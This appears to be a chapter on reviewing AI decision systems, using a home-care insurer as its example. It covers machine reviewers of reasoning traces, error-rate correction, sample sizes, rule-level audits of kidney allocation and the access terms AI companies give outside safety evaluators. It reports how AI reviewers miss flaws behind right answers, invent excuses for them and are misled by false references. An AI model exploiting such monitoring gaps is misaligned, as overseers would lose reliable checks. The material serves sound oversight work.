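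In studies of AI, whether good reasoning went with right answers depended on what counted as good reasoning. Sound reasoning went with right answers in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, but following recommended steps more closely did not in the agent study by Gritta and colleagues. Checking for false statements in a closed problem is very different from checking whether an agent followed a procedure, and the insurer can't assume its own checklist is more like the first. Comparing checklist scores with decided appeals will help only if enough of those claims were wrongly decided.

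## Using AI models to review reasoning

At 20 minutes each, human review of the home-care insurer's 10,000 monthly decisions would take more than 3,300 hours. A machine reviewer, an AI model that checks the reasoning of an AI system, can read every decision in a small fraction of that time. Sometimes there is no practical alternative. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had AI agents analyse their transcripts even though they considered the agents unreliable. But an insurer can't interpret the results unless it knows how often its machine reviewer is wrong.

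### What a machine reviewer reads and returns

Most machine reviewers are general-purpose language models with special instructions. They receive the question, the trace, the final answer and sometimes a reference answer, which experts consider right. Software often numbers the steps in the trace before the model receives it.

The reviewing models in *Reasoning Jury* return a list of faults. For each fault, they must describe what went wrong, name the step, rate the severity and quote the passage. They must also rewrite any criticism that would fit a different problem equally well. In one case, a solution stated that every root of an equation except 1 has an absolute value below 1. The reviewing model named the step, quoted the sentence and gave a root of −2 as a counterexample, which a person can check in seconds.

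A machine reviewer can also fill in a checklist. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used a small model to answer set questions about reasoning traces, such as whether the final answer differed from the one reached in the reasoning. The team read a sample of the results and found very few obvious errors, but gave no error rate.

An AI reviewer can check whether each step follows from the facts and the earlier steps, or it can solve the problem afresh and compare answers. Solving afresh is outcome review, with the reviewer's own answer in place of a known result. Suppose the doctor had expected the woman with the broken hip to recover within six weeks. An AI reviewer that decided her claim afresh would refuse it because of the duration, find that the insurer's model had also refused it, and pass the trace even though it still contained the error "already covered".

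### Flawed solutions with right answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models can find bad reasoning behind a right answer. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and created flawed versions in four ways:

- They removed a fact from the question, so the solution relied on information that was no longer there.
- They shuffled the steps.
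- They deleted an essential step.
- They had an AI model write a circular solution that asserted the answer without deriving it.

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions, all of which kept the original answer. Nine models graded them from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The instructions gave a shuffled solution as an example of work that deserves a 1.

Every model could solve at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. The models also gave full marks to more than 90 per cent of sound solutions and caught at least 97 per cent of flawed solutions with wrong answers. They caught far fewer flawed solutions with right answers: 25 per cent for OpenAI's o1, 52 per cent for GPT-5, 79 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which did best. They mostly recognised circular reasoning, but many models accepted shuffled solutions and all did poorly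 when a step was missing.

In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution subtracted 20 from 60 to get 40, then stated that the stops were 25 miles apart without using the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the missing subtraction mentally. Similarly, if the trace for a claim had no finding on dressing, a machine reviewer might infer one from the nurse's assessment and pass the trace, although the insurer still had no recorded reason.

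Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A shuffled solution contains everything a reader needs, so a model that passes one may only be ignoring a strict grading standard. A solution that relies on a fact not given in the question has a much more serious flaw.

Sun and colleagues also gave 195 American adults a set of the easier problems. The participants caught 74.5 per cent of the flaws behind right answers, slightly below their 80.8 per cent accuracy at solving problems. However, they marked down 17 per cent of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5 per cent. The study therefore shows that people's ability to review is much closer to their ability to solve than the models' is, but not that people review better than the best models.

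To find out why the models failed, the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the models' reasoning while grading. On many flawed solutions, the models had solved the problem themselves, then overlooked the flaw or invented an excuse for it. Haiku's labels are not very reliable. On 100 examples, they matched the researchers' hand labels 73 per cent of the time on whether the model had solved the problem afresh or traced the solution's steps, and 75 per cent on how it had treated the flaw. Kappa for the 73 per cent agreement works out at only 0.45.

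An experiment on four open models gives stronger evidence. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had passed and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Depending on the model, between 50 and 87 per cent of the verdicts changed from pass to fail. A careful reviewer would have rejected both versions, because the original solutions were already flawed and a wrong final answer is an error in its own right.

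### How closely machine reviewers match people

Machine reviewers agree with people most on narrow questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-20b to check mathematical solutions against items written for each problem, such as whether the solution expanded a product correctly to a stated formula. Two of the researchers checked the same 664 items and agreed with the model on 89.3 per cent of them (kappa 0.76). They agreed with it on which step was relevant 80.7 per cent of the time.

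When the model reviewed the same solutions ten times, its verdicts on the items agreed 98 per cent of the time. That shows it was consistent, but it could have been repeating the same mistakes.

AI models have more difficulty matching people's broad scores. Pathak and colleagues had ten people score 500 traces on the four dimensions of their rubric, then compared these scores with those from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73 and were within one point of each other 78 per cent of the time, but two reviewers picking scores at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52 per cent of the time. Only one person scored each trace, so it's unclear how often two people would have agreed.

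### Finding the step that went wrong

If a machine reviewer reports only that a trace is flawed, a person has to search the whole trace for the error. *Reasoning Jury* measured how well models find faulty steps in 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. Its score, out of 100, combines the share of faulty steps a model flags with the share of sound steps it passes. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, mainly because Opus missed more than a third of the faulty steps. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

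Several cheap reviewers can do better than one expensive one. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed each solution separately and then debated their findings. No copy scored above about 69 alone, but together they scored 82.3. Their combined review cost about 6 cents per solution, or roughly $620 for 10,000 solutions, compared with 40 cents per solution for a single review by Opus.

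Most of the gain came from pooling the faults that different reviewers found. Requiring a majority to flag the same step lost much of that gain, and panels using this rule found only 38 to 63 per cent of the faulty steps. An insurer that uses several machine reviewers to screen claims should therefore look at faults that only one of them reports, although this means more false alarms.

These scores measure only whether the models found the right step, and a model can do that but still misdescribe the error. As a partial check, the researchers had another model retry problems after the panel had found faults in its solutions. It got 71.2 per cent right when told only which steps were faulty and 76.2 per cent when also given the panel's explanations, so they contained some useful information.

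*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that errors in traces rarely affected the final answer, often because the model changed its approach or corrected itself. A machine reviewer, like a human one, should therefore report whether the conclusion depends on the error.

### Faults in long agent transcripts

Review becomes much harder when an agent takes dozens of steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in transcripts of agents repairing software, operating computers and analysing scientific data. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people judged each transcript separately, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

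Six leading models then looked for the first mistake in each failed run. The highest success rates were 26.8 per cent for software and 32.3 per cent for computer use, and accuracy fell as transcripts got longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but each either flagged too many sound runs or missed too many failures. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which used other agents, also found that models' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of transcripts.

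These percentages mean little without a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of transcripts from AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1 per cent of first errors occurred at the first step. A program that always guessed the first step would therefore score 68.1 per cent without reading the transcripts. Always guessing the same step would work less well on Rahman and colleagues' test, where first errors are spread widely across the transcripts.

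Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to find the first mistake in a transcript, using about 1,900 labelled examples. It was more accurate than the much larger general-purpose models, and it also worked on scientific tasks, which were not in its training data. But about 43 per cent of the failed runs had no single mistake that decided the outcome, so for those runs a reviewer needs to describe how the problem built up.

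An AI reviewer's findings can also get lost after the review. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. An AI model reviewed every conversation, and a separate automatic check decided whether it passed. The check failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but a person who read them found 23 distinct defects.

The reviewing model wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's basket or with confirming the order, but the form had no category for either, so 113 of them ended up under "brand voice". The automatic check ignored the form and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped working or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the notes were correct, and a reviewer that flags more than half of conversations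 may raise many false alarms.

### What can sway a machine reviewer

The physics study by Yeadon's group showed that a false reference answer can mislead a machine reviewer. This matters in practice because *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined six physics benchmarks and found flaws in the materials or grading of all six. The rule that reviewers score the reasoning before seeing an appeal ruling therefore applies to machine reviewers too.

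A reviewer may also favour text from its own model family. Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, along with a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order of answers. In Pathak and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini scored within one point of GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, 82 per cent of the time, but within one point of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 75 per cent of the time. This suggests that related models may miss the same errors, though it doesn't show favouritism. If the insurer's model and its reviewer both tend to treat a relative's help as removing a need, the reviewer will pass the error. *Reasoning Jury* kept the models whose traces it studied off the panel, and the insurer can do the same by choosing a reviewer from another company.

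The effect of the instructions' wording varies widely. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 at finding faulty mathematical steps with a simple prompt and 83.9 with a much more elaborate one, a difference that chance could explain. But in Beesetty's study, Claude agreed much more closely with people about "compositional collapse" once it had the same instructions as they did. The instructions probably mattered more there because this type of failure is less clearly defined than a wrong step in algebra. An insurer that rewords its instructions should test the reviewer again.

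### Testing the reviewer with known errors

Published scores for mathematics say little about how well a model will review insurance claims. The insurer has to measure this itself:

1. Fix the reviewer's model version, its instructions and the documents it receives.
2. Take 100 decisions that experts consider sound and plant one error in each trace. For example, change a finding to "already covered", delete the finding on one activity, or raise the threshold from two activities to three.
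3. In half of these cases, leave the decision itself right. A claim that fails on duration works well, because a reviewer that only solves the claim afresh will miss the planted error.
4. Have people label a random sample of ordinary decisions without seeing the machine reviewer's verdicts.
5. Calculate the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of flawed decisions it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound decisions it passes.

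The random sample must include decisions that the machine reviewer passed, or the insurer won't learn which errors the reviewer misses. Planted errors are useful because a random sample contains few flawed decisions. But they may be easier to spot than real errors, so the insurer should compare the share of each that the reviewer catches.

People miss flaws too. When two people separately labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If a person misses a flaw that the machine reviewer finds, the insurer will wrongly count the machine's finding as a false alarm. Someone should therefore reread every case where the person and the machine disagree.

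### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose the machine reviewer flags 12 per cent of the insurer's 10,000 decisions. Its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95. The 1,200 flags include flawed decisions that it caught and sound decisions that it flagged by mistake:

share flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

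true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3 per cent.

| | Flawed decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 747 | 453 | 1,200 |
| Passed | 186 | 8,614 | 8,800 |
| Total | 933 | 9,067 | 10,000 |

The reviewer passes 95 per cent of sound decisions, but there are so many sound decisions that more than a third of the flags are false. The formula corrects the total but can't be used to identify the 453 false flags or the 186 missed flaws.

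The corrected rate is also uncertain, because the insurer has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating a confidence interval. If the insurer's estimates come from 100 flawed and 100 sound decisions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 14 per cent, which is too wide to be very useful. With 500 sound decisions instead of 100, it narrows to about 7 to 12 per cent. Extra sound decisions help most here because small errors in the specificity have a large effect. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the true rate would be only 2.9 per cent.

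The share of flawed decisions in the test doesn't have to match the share in daily work, so the insurer can plant any number of errors. But the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity have to be the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made this assumption when it measured GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of comments on scientific papers and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. If the insurer's reviewer is good at checking claims about broken hips but poor at checking claims about dementia, the insurer needs separate estimates for each.

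The correction is unreliable for a very poor reviewer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. If they add up to 1.05, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the result by 20 points. The formula also fails when a reviewer flags nothing. The ordering agent's automatic check found no failures in 100 conversations, so the formula gives a true rate of zero or less, although a person had found 23 defects.

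### Proof checkers and their limits

Software that checks mathematical proofs can be much stricter than a language model. In the programming language Lean, people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a complete proof passes, nobody needs to trust its author or read its steps.

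Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A programmer who wants to state that two dates are the same might number the days and write that the first date minus the second is zero. But this is also true whenever the first date is earlier, so Lean could verify a proof of the statement even when the dates are different.

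The insurer could write in Lean the rule that it pays if a claimant needs help with at least two activities and will need it for at least 90 days. If the programmer's definition counted only needs that nobody is already meeting, Lean would accept a proof that the woman with the broken hip doesn't qualify. Every step of the proof would be valid, but the refusal would be wrong. The mistake would be easier to find and correct, though, because it would be in one definition that applies to every claim.

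Most decisions about people can't be put entirely in this form. No definition settles in advance whether a husband who steadies his wife's elbow is giving physical help. The facts come from letters and assessments that may be vague, contradictory or forged, and a proof can't establish that a nurse observed the claimant accurately. An employer that wants a "suitable" applicant hasn't stated a rule that determines who qualifies.

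An ordinary program can still check parts of a decision exactly, without a language model. Once someone has decided which activities count, the program can add them up, compare the total with the threshold and check which version of the policy was in force. The insurer can reserve the machine reviewer for comparing the trace with the file and the policy. A program can't do that comparison, and it is where the reviewer's error rates matter most.

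## Which decisions to review, who reviews them, and what a finding leads to

A machine reviewer can read all of the home-care insurer's 10,000 decisions a month, but people have to check its work, and they can read only a small share of the decisions. The number they read and the way the insurer picks them determine what it can learn.

### How many decisions to read

Suppose the insurer wants to show that fewer than 1 per cent of its decisions rest on flawed reasoning. If exactly 1 per cent did, the probability that *n* randomly drawn decisions were all sound would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So if reviewers read 299 random decisions and all of them pass, the insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

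If reviewers find no instances of a problem in a random sample of decisions, dividing 3 by the number they read gives an approximate upper limit on its rate, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 decisions (exactly 2,995). The total number of decisions hardly matters, so an insurer that made a million a month would still need to read 299 to show a rate below 1 per cent.

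Often some of the 299 will fail.

| Flawed decisions among 299 | Best estimate of the rate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

After one failure, the insurer can no longer rule out a flaw rate above 1 per cent, but it hasn't shown that the rate is that high. A system with flaws in 0.2 per cent of its decisions would have at least one failure in 299 about 45 per cent of the time. The insurer can allow for this by planning a larger sample, such as 473 decisions with one failure permitted or 628 with two, but it has to choose before it starts. If it reads 299, finds one failure and only then extends the sample to 473, a system with a flaw rate of exactly 1 per cent will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

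These figures assume that reviewers catch every flaw. If they catch three in four, a true flaw rate of 1 per cent looks like 0.75 per cent, and the insurer needs 398 clean decisions instead of 299. If a record is incomplete and the reviewer answers "cannot tell", the insurer can't count that decision as a pass. If it leaves such decisions out, it may be leaving out the worst ones.

### Random samples and targeted samples

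A low overall rate of flawed decisions can hide a high rate among the people with the most at stake. If the insurer refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 claims and every flawed decision is a refusal, an overall rate of 1 per cent means that 5 per cent of refusals are flawed. The insurer should therefore draw a separate random sample of refusals. It can still calculate an overall rate by giving the results for refusals a weight of one-fifth and those for payments a weight of four-fifths.

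Targeted samples are better than random ones for finding flaws. Suppose 200 of the month's decisions are flawed and 100 claimants complain, 40 of them about a flawed decision. Reading all 100 complaints would reveal 40 flaws, while reading 299 random decisions would reveal about six.

However, the 40 per cent is the flaw rate among decisions that drew complaints, not among all decisions. Pooling the two samples would give 46 flaws in 399 decisions, or 11.5 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent. The 90 per cent figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit has the same weakness if it comes from appeals. The complaints also leave out the other 160 people with flawed decisions, who may not know anything went wrong. A targeted sample can also make a system look too good. If the insurer reviews only its most expensive claims, and claims officers already check those carefully, it will find fewer flaws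 than in ordinary claims.

The insurer needs both a random sample and a targeted one, and should report them separately. The random sample gives the rate. The targeted sample can include claims where a mistake would do the most harm, contested claims, and odd ones, such as those where the model's decision changes on a rerun.

### What a review costs

The staff time needed is the number of cases times the reviewers per case times the minutes per review. At 20 minutes per review, 299 claims take about 100 hours with one reviewer per claim. Using three reviewers per claim would make the scores more reliable but take 299 hours. If an hour costs $60, the review costs $5,980 with one reviewer per claim and $17,940 with three.

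A cheaper plan is for a second reviewer to read only the claims the first one flagged, plus a random tenth of the rest to look for missed flaws. If the first reviewer flags 15, the second reads 43, and the whole review takes 114 hours and costs $6,840, or 68 cents for each decision the system made that month.

The hourly rate is invented, and the 20 minutes has to cover opening the file, comparing the trace with the policy and copying out passages. Training, reruns, disagreements between reviewers and reopened claims all cost extra. Long agent transcripts cost much more to review. The Hugging Face investigation used roughly $300 of model time per transcript, and at that rate 299 transcripts would cost about $90,000.

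### Reviewing rules instead of cases

Reviewers can save much of this time if a system applies the same readable rule to many cases. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this with kidney transplants. In the United States, nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys that surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. The organisations that place kidneys normally offer each one to patients in a fixed order of priority. If they expect many refusals, they may offer it out of order to place it before it deteriorates, but this passes over people who were ahead in the queue.

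Pollack and colleagues trained models on past offers to predict the chance, *p*, that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 for removing an easy-to-place one. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − *p* for keeping a kidney in the queue and 0.5 × *p* for removing it. The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so the kidney should leave the queue when *p* is lower than that.

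Two of the models consist of readable rules about groups of donors. A rule decides a case only if the whole 99 per cent confidence interval for its group lies on one side of two-thirds. The rules decided 20,181 of the 21,574 test kidneys. For the other 1,393, either neither model had a rule that met this condition or the two models gave conflicting decisions.

All the settled cases were based on only 113 rules. In a trial audit, an AI agent built on GPT-6 compared these rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians, and reversing eight, but nobody carried out the reversals.

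Reviewing rules takes much less time than reviewing every case, since there is one rule for about every 190 kidneys. At 20 minutes per kidney, reading all 21,574 cases would take almost 7,200 hours. The 113 rules would take about 900 hours, even if an expert spent a full eight-hour day on each. Reviewing rules also reaches rare groups that a random sample can miss. One of the eight rules applied to only 51 of the test kidneys, and about half of all random samples of 299 kidneys would include none of them.

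The trial is much weaker evidence of how many of the rules are bad. The agent chose its own literature and criteria, its instructions encouraged it to be permissive about keeping or reversing rules, and no clinician validated the results. One proposed reversal also shows how a reviewer can answer the wrong question. The rule removes kidneys from the queue if they have a good overall quality score but very high creatinine, unless the donor died from lack of oxygen. The agent cited studies suggesting that a donor's acute kidney injury needn't shorten the life of the transplant. But the rule predicts whether hospitals will accept a kidney, not whether the kidney is good. If doctors keep refusing these kidneys, returning them to the queue could waste more of them. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge, of a similar rule, that doctors' behaviour would also have to change.

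A review of rules also misses cases that no rule settled, and it can't show that someone typed the wrong creatinine value for a particular donor. Some systems have no readable rules. The most accurate model in the kidney study had none, but it was right 81.5 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the readable rules with that model as a backup (80.2 per cent).

The home-care insurer's language model has no such rules either. Reviewers should still start with its instructions and the policy, but if the error is in neither, they have to look for it in individual decisions. They can group refusals by the reason given and read a few from each group, but the model may not treat all the claims in a group alike. A review of rules would work much better for the Australian home-care algorithm, if reviewers could see its rules.

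The kidney study also suggests a way to choose targeted cases. When both sets of rules reached the same decision, it matched the historical outcome 85 per cent of the time. When only one set was certain enough to decide, its decision matched about 57 or 61 per cent of the time, depending on the set. A decision that two methods don't both support is therefore a good candidate for human review.

### Who should do the reviewing

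A reviewer shouldn't lose anything by reporting a fault. This rules out the employee who wrote the model's instructions, and probably anyone whose bonus depends on how many claims the system handles. The reviewer also has to know the subject. An AI engineer could find a missing log entry but might not know whether steadying someone's elbow counts as physical help. A claims officer might know that but overlook the missing entry, so a pair of reviewers can cover both.

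They also need access to people as well as files, because some evidence is not in any decision record. The insurer couldn't establish when a sentence was added to the model's instructions, and the simplest way to find out might have been to ask the staff who edited them.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a method for this kind of inquiry. Unlike Diakopoulos, they use "assurance" for an evaluation that covers both a system's results and the process that produced them, takes place throughout the system's life, and aims to improve it. The method has four parts:

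- A responsibility matrix lists what each group, from managers to the people affected, should do at each stage of the system's life.
- An interview protocol has questions for each group about whether it did those things.
- A maturity matrix is a rubric for judging the process and its results against good practice.
- A report template includes recommendations for improvement.

At the home-care insurer, the responsibility matrix might show that the legal department owns the policy and the technical team owns the instructions, but that nobody is assigned to compare them. A reviewer could read 299 traces without discovering this, and the same kind of error would return after the next policy change.

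Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. They report early signs that it is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But the researchers ran both trials themselves and did not try to show that a better process leads to better results.

### The terms that AI companies give outside evaluators

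Outside reviewers depend on the organisation under review for their evidence, and often for permission to publish it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated these terms with groups that assess the safety of their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators but, according to people familiar with the talks, sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. They also choose their evaluators.

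Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its results. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to own no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

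Even without a veto, a company can redact much of a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Readers know about the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether any findings depended on them.

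OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can work at OpenAI for six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning traces. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

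*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that.

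Critics consider the access too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that access to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

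An evaluator can also depend on a company for money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs.

The home-care insurer's outside reviewers won't usually need trade secrets about how a model was trained, so the insurer has less reason to restrict them, but it must protect claimants' medical information. One of Transluce's terms would be useful in any contract and adds almost no work. It requires the reviewer to publish what access it requested, what the organisation refused, and how this affected the conclusions. The insurer should also let the reviewer draw the random sample.

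### What a finding should lead to

Suppose a reviewer finds the words "already covered" in the refusal of the claim made by the woman with the broken hip, and a second reviewer confirms the fault. The insurer should first reopen her claim and have a claims officer decide it from the documents, without waiting to find out why the model refused it.

Then it has to look for other people in her position. Searching old traces for "already covered" is quick but misses every trace where the same mistake is worded differently. It is better to select refusals whose files mention help from a relative, friend or neighbour. If 350 of the month's 2,000 refusals fit that description, reading them all takes about 117 hours. To check the search, reviewers can read 299 random refusals from the remaining 1,650. If none contains the error, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the search missed no more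 than about 16 people.

Meanwhile the model is still deciding claims. The insurer can correct the instructions, stop using the model for some claims, or suspend it entirely. The second option resembles the kidney audit's referrals to physicians. Claims officers would take over the roughly 350 claims a month that involve informal help, which would require another 117 hours, and the model would handle the rest. If the search had found many unrelated kinds of error, the insurer would have no such group to separate out. It should then at least stop the model from refusing claims, which would leave people to decide about 2,000 claims a month.

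A correction needs to be tested too. The insurer can repeat the changed-input test on the claims that went wrong, then draw a new random sample of decisions made after the change, because the old sample only covers decisions made before it.

The insurer also has to tell the people affected, including those who never complained, since they may have accepted the refusal or paid for care themselves. A useful letter would explain the mistake in one sentence and state the new decision, any money owed and how to challenge the result. It should also reopen any appeal period that ended while the claimant was relying on a wrong explanation.

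Some findings warrant only part of this. If the model misread one nurse's handwriting and a search finds no similar case, reopening the claim and telling the claimant may be enough. If the trace is missing, the insurer can decide the claim anew, but it should also fix its record-keeping.

### Information without accountability

None of these steps follows automatically from a review. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information but don't ensure accountability, and that courts, regulators, journalists or the public then have to understand and use that information. Kim and colleagues likewise observe that audits rarely hold organisations to account. According to research they cite, this is partly because auditors focus narrowly on a model's outputs, which keeps them from understanding the organisation around the model.

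A finding can still have effects when no one is required to act on it. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field are calling for new regulation. But no one had to respond to the report. An organisation that dislikes a finding can also attack the method, which is why Diakopoulos wants auditors to state clearly the questions they asked, the thresholds they used and the limits of their samples. For example, an insurer could dismiss a finding that 40 per cent of its decisions are flawed if the reviewers sampled only decisions that people had complained about.

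The insurer can make its own reviews harder to ignore if, before each one begins, it names a manager who must answer every finding in writing within 30 days. The manager could reject a finding but would have to give reasons, and the reviewer could take a disagreement to the board. Transluce can escalate in a similar way, from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the board committee. In both cases, the organisation still makes the final decision. Only a regulator, an ombudsman or a court can take a wrongly refused claimant's case further, and some of them can only make recommendations.

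### When passing becomes routine

Reviewers may start passing decisions without reading them, much as the Copenhagen operating teams recorded checks they hadn't done. Planting a few errors is enough to detect this. If the insurer hides ten among the 299 claims, a reviewer who catches three-quarters of errors has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all ten. A reviewer who finds none is therefore almost certainly not reading the files properly. The insurer has to leave out the planted claims when it calculates the rate.

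A narrow review can also be mistaken for a broad one. In early December 2026, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of its assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't assess will matter more than any conclusion it reaches about the rest.

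Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects on more basic grounds to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI systems escape human control. An insurer has less excuse for not making testable claims, since it can say, for example, "In March, fewer than 1 per cent of refusals by this version of the model applied a condition that is not in the policy." A pass covers only that month, version and kind of error, and it lapses when the insurer changes the model, the instructions or the policy.
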